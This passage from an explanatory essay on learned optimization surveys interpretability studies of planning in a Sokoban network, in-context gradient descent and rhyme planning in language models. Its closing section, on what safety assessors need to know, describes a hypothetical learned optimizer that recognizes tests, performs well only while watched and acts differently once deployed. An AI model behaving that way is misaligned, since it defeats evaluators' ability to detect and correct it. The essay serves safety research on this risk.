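They distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which they defined as generating several complete or partial plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no representation of the plans' values in the network. The benefit of thinking time also didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

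In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) came to a different view of the same kind of network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their probes showed routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembled a search from both ends at once. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one, but the evidence that the network evaluated plans came mainly from examples.

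Bush and colleagues' interventions provide stronger evidence that the network uses its plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to make the network plan the long one. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's route and 80.6% for a box's. Vectors from untrained probes worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. But such an edit would also work if the network had stored the plan, so it doesn't show how the network finds its plans.

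In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights. The network has a set of channels, each with one activation per square of the maze. A high activation in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. When they erased what 37 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels.

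The network builds a path as follows:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets activate the first few squares of possible paths.
2. Other weights extend each path one square at a time. In a "right" channel, for example, activation on one square adds activation on the next square to the right.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation, which spreads back along the path and erases it.
4. If two paths disagree about which way to push a box, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this, both paths stayed active.

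The weights in the second step contain part of a transition rule: moving right leads to the next square on the right. The same weights apply to every square, so by Evans's criterion they contain a rule and not a list, although the architecture forces this sharing. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, but multiplying these weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues have now concluded that the network is a learned optimizer that acts on its environment. Their work is the best evidence for learned search discussed here because they traced how alternatives arise, compete and disappear. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. They compare the activations in the path channels to a measure of value, but these activations don't record a path's length, even though training penalized every step. Shorter paths tend to win because they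 reach the box sooner. More measurements wouldn't settle whether this counts as optimization, because someone who requires a separate score for each complete plan could still say that the network finds good plans without optimizing, while someone who accepts competition between partial paths would call it search.

### Gradient descent in a single pass

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, proposes that it does so by running gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, within a single forward pass.

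Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the network has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. A simple learner could assume that $y = wx$, start with $w=0$, and take one step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared error on the examples. Its new weight and its prediction are

$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = wx = \sum_i y_i\,(\eta\, x_i x)$$

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, $w$ is 2 and the prediction for $x=3$ is 6. The last expression is a weighted sum of the earlier $y$ values, which is what a simplified attention layer computes. One layer can therefore take one step of gradient descent, and several layers can take several. Von Oswald and his co-workers report finding this construction in trained transformers made only of simplified attention layers. They expected it to explain only part of how real transformers learn from a prompt.

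But the layer can also be described as a fixed formula that weights each $y_i$ by how similar $x_i$ is to the new $x$. The layer has no separate component for the squared error. If the objective were the absolute error, the same step would give $w=0.6$ and a prediction of 1.8, and the layer would have to use the sign of each $y_i$ instead of its value. So the layer seems closer to the formula for the counter game than to the search program.

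*Context Collapse* (2026) contrasts gradient descent with another explanation, in which the transformer infers a hidden task from the examples by Bayesian inference. In simple cases the two coincide. If the learner also pays a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ for large weights, the value of $w$ that minimizes the total is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

Bayes's rule gives the same value as the average of $w$ if the noise is normally distributed and $w$ has a suitable normal prior centred on zero. With the same two examples and $\lambda = 1$, both methods give $10/6$, or about 1.67. A network that outputs the right prediction could therefore be minimizing an error or doing amortized inference.

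*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to sequence prediction, where the network would fit a small model of each sequence as it reads. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports overwhelming evidence for this kind of optimization on simple learning tasks but very little on complex ones, and calls for better methods of distinguishing it from other ways of learning from a prompt.

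Even if language models run gradient descent internally, this might not be the kind of optimization that worries safety researchers. *thoughts on dangerous learned optimization* argues that searching for the vector that best fits some data is different from trying to change the world, and that there is no strong reason to think such a search is dangerous.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Some language models represent a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and co-workers had a model complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed its internal features for "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit". The model had therefore represented the rhyme early and used it, which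 is planning in a weak sense. But it could have got "rabbit" from "grab it" by simple association, without comparing possible endings.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position in the text as an active part of planning only if replacing the activations there changes the rhyme. It isn't enough that a probe can predict the rhyme from those activations.

Planning could also affect the words before the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it represents the rhyme at the end of the first line and then writes words in the second line that lead towards it. By this standard, it reports evidence of planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the representation of the rhyme in the Qwen-3 models. Weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another changed the rhyme in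 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But when the unedited model continued from the words leading up to the new rhyme, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so those words did not lead strongly towards the new one.

None of these results shows search. To show it, researchers would have to find several candidate endings in the activations and something that scores them. They would then have to change the scores and see whether the model picks a different ending. A model that writes out its reasoning could search in its text by listing options and comparing them, even if no single forward pass contains a search. Millidge regards such written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization.

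### What does a safety assessor need to know?

Someone deciding whether to use a trained agent can learn a lot from testing it, without settling whether it is an optimizer. They can test how it performs when given more time. The Sokoban network did better with a few extra steps but slightly worse with more than 16. The tests should also include any program that will run alongside the network. With enough search, the complete Leela engine solved the puzzles that its network had got wrong, so testing the network alone would have underestimated the engine.

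An assessor needs to test the agent that trained on red doors in a setting where doors are blue and some other objects are red. If the agent heads for the red objects, it has learned the wrong goal, whether it searches for routes or has learned to approach red things by habit. The assessor can then put new obstacles in its way. An agent that still reaches the red objects is more worrying than one that gets stuck, because it can pursue the wrong goal competently.

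Hubinger and colleagues, however, argue that the internal difference matters most in situations unlike training. A learned optimizer computes its behaviour from its objective, so they expect it to keep pursuing that objective when circumstances change. Millidge claims that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. If either is right, an assessor who tests only a limited range of situations could miss what the system would do in others.

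The counter game supports part of this argument. Tests with up to 20 counters can't distinguish the three programs, but inspecting them shows that the table has no entry for 21. However, the formula is right for every pile and doesn't search, so a system can generalize perfectly without being an optimizer. Leela's network shows that a system can also contain look-ahead and still fail in unfamiliar positions. Knowing which components a system has and how they affect its output is more useful than knowing whether to call it an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

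The internal difference has a clearer effect when the goal changes. If whoever takes the last counter now loses, the search program plays perfectly after one change to how it scores the end of the game. The table needs 15 of its 20 entries replaced. The formula only needs to subtract one before dividing, but somebody has to work that out. In a system with a separate objective, a small edit or a little further training might therefore redirect all its skill to a different goal. Researchers can test for this by changing the suspected objective and checking whether the system pursues the new one competently in many situations. Bush and colleagues made less ambitious edits to the Sokoban network, which changed the agent's route but not its goal.

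Behaviour is least informative if a system can recognize a test. Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned optimizer that models the base objective and does well on it only as a means to some other goal. It might pass every test and then act differently in use. A learned mapping that does no search could also behave well only in tests if its training had rewarded that, so ruling out search wouldn't show that the system is safe. An assessor would have to look inside the network for whatever distinguishes tests from real use, then change it to see whether the behaviour changes.
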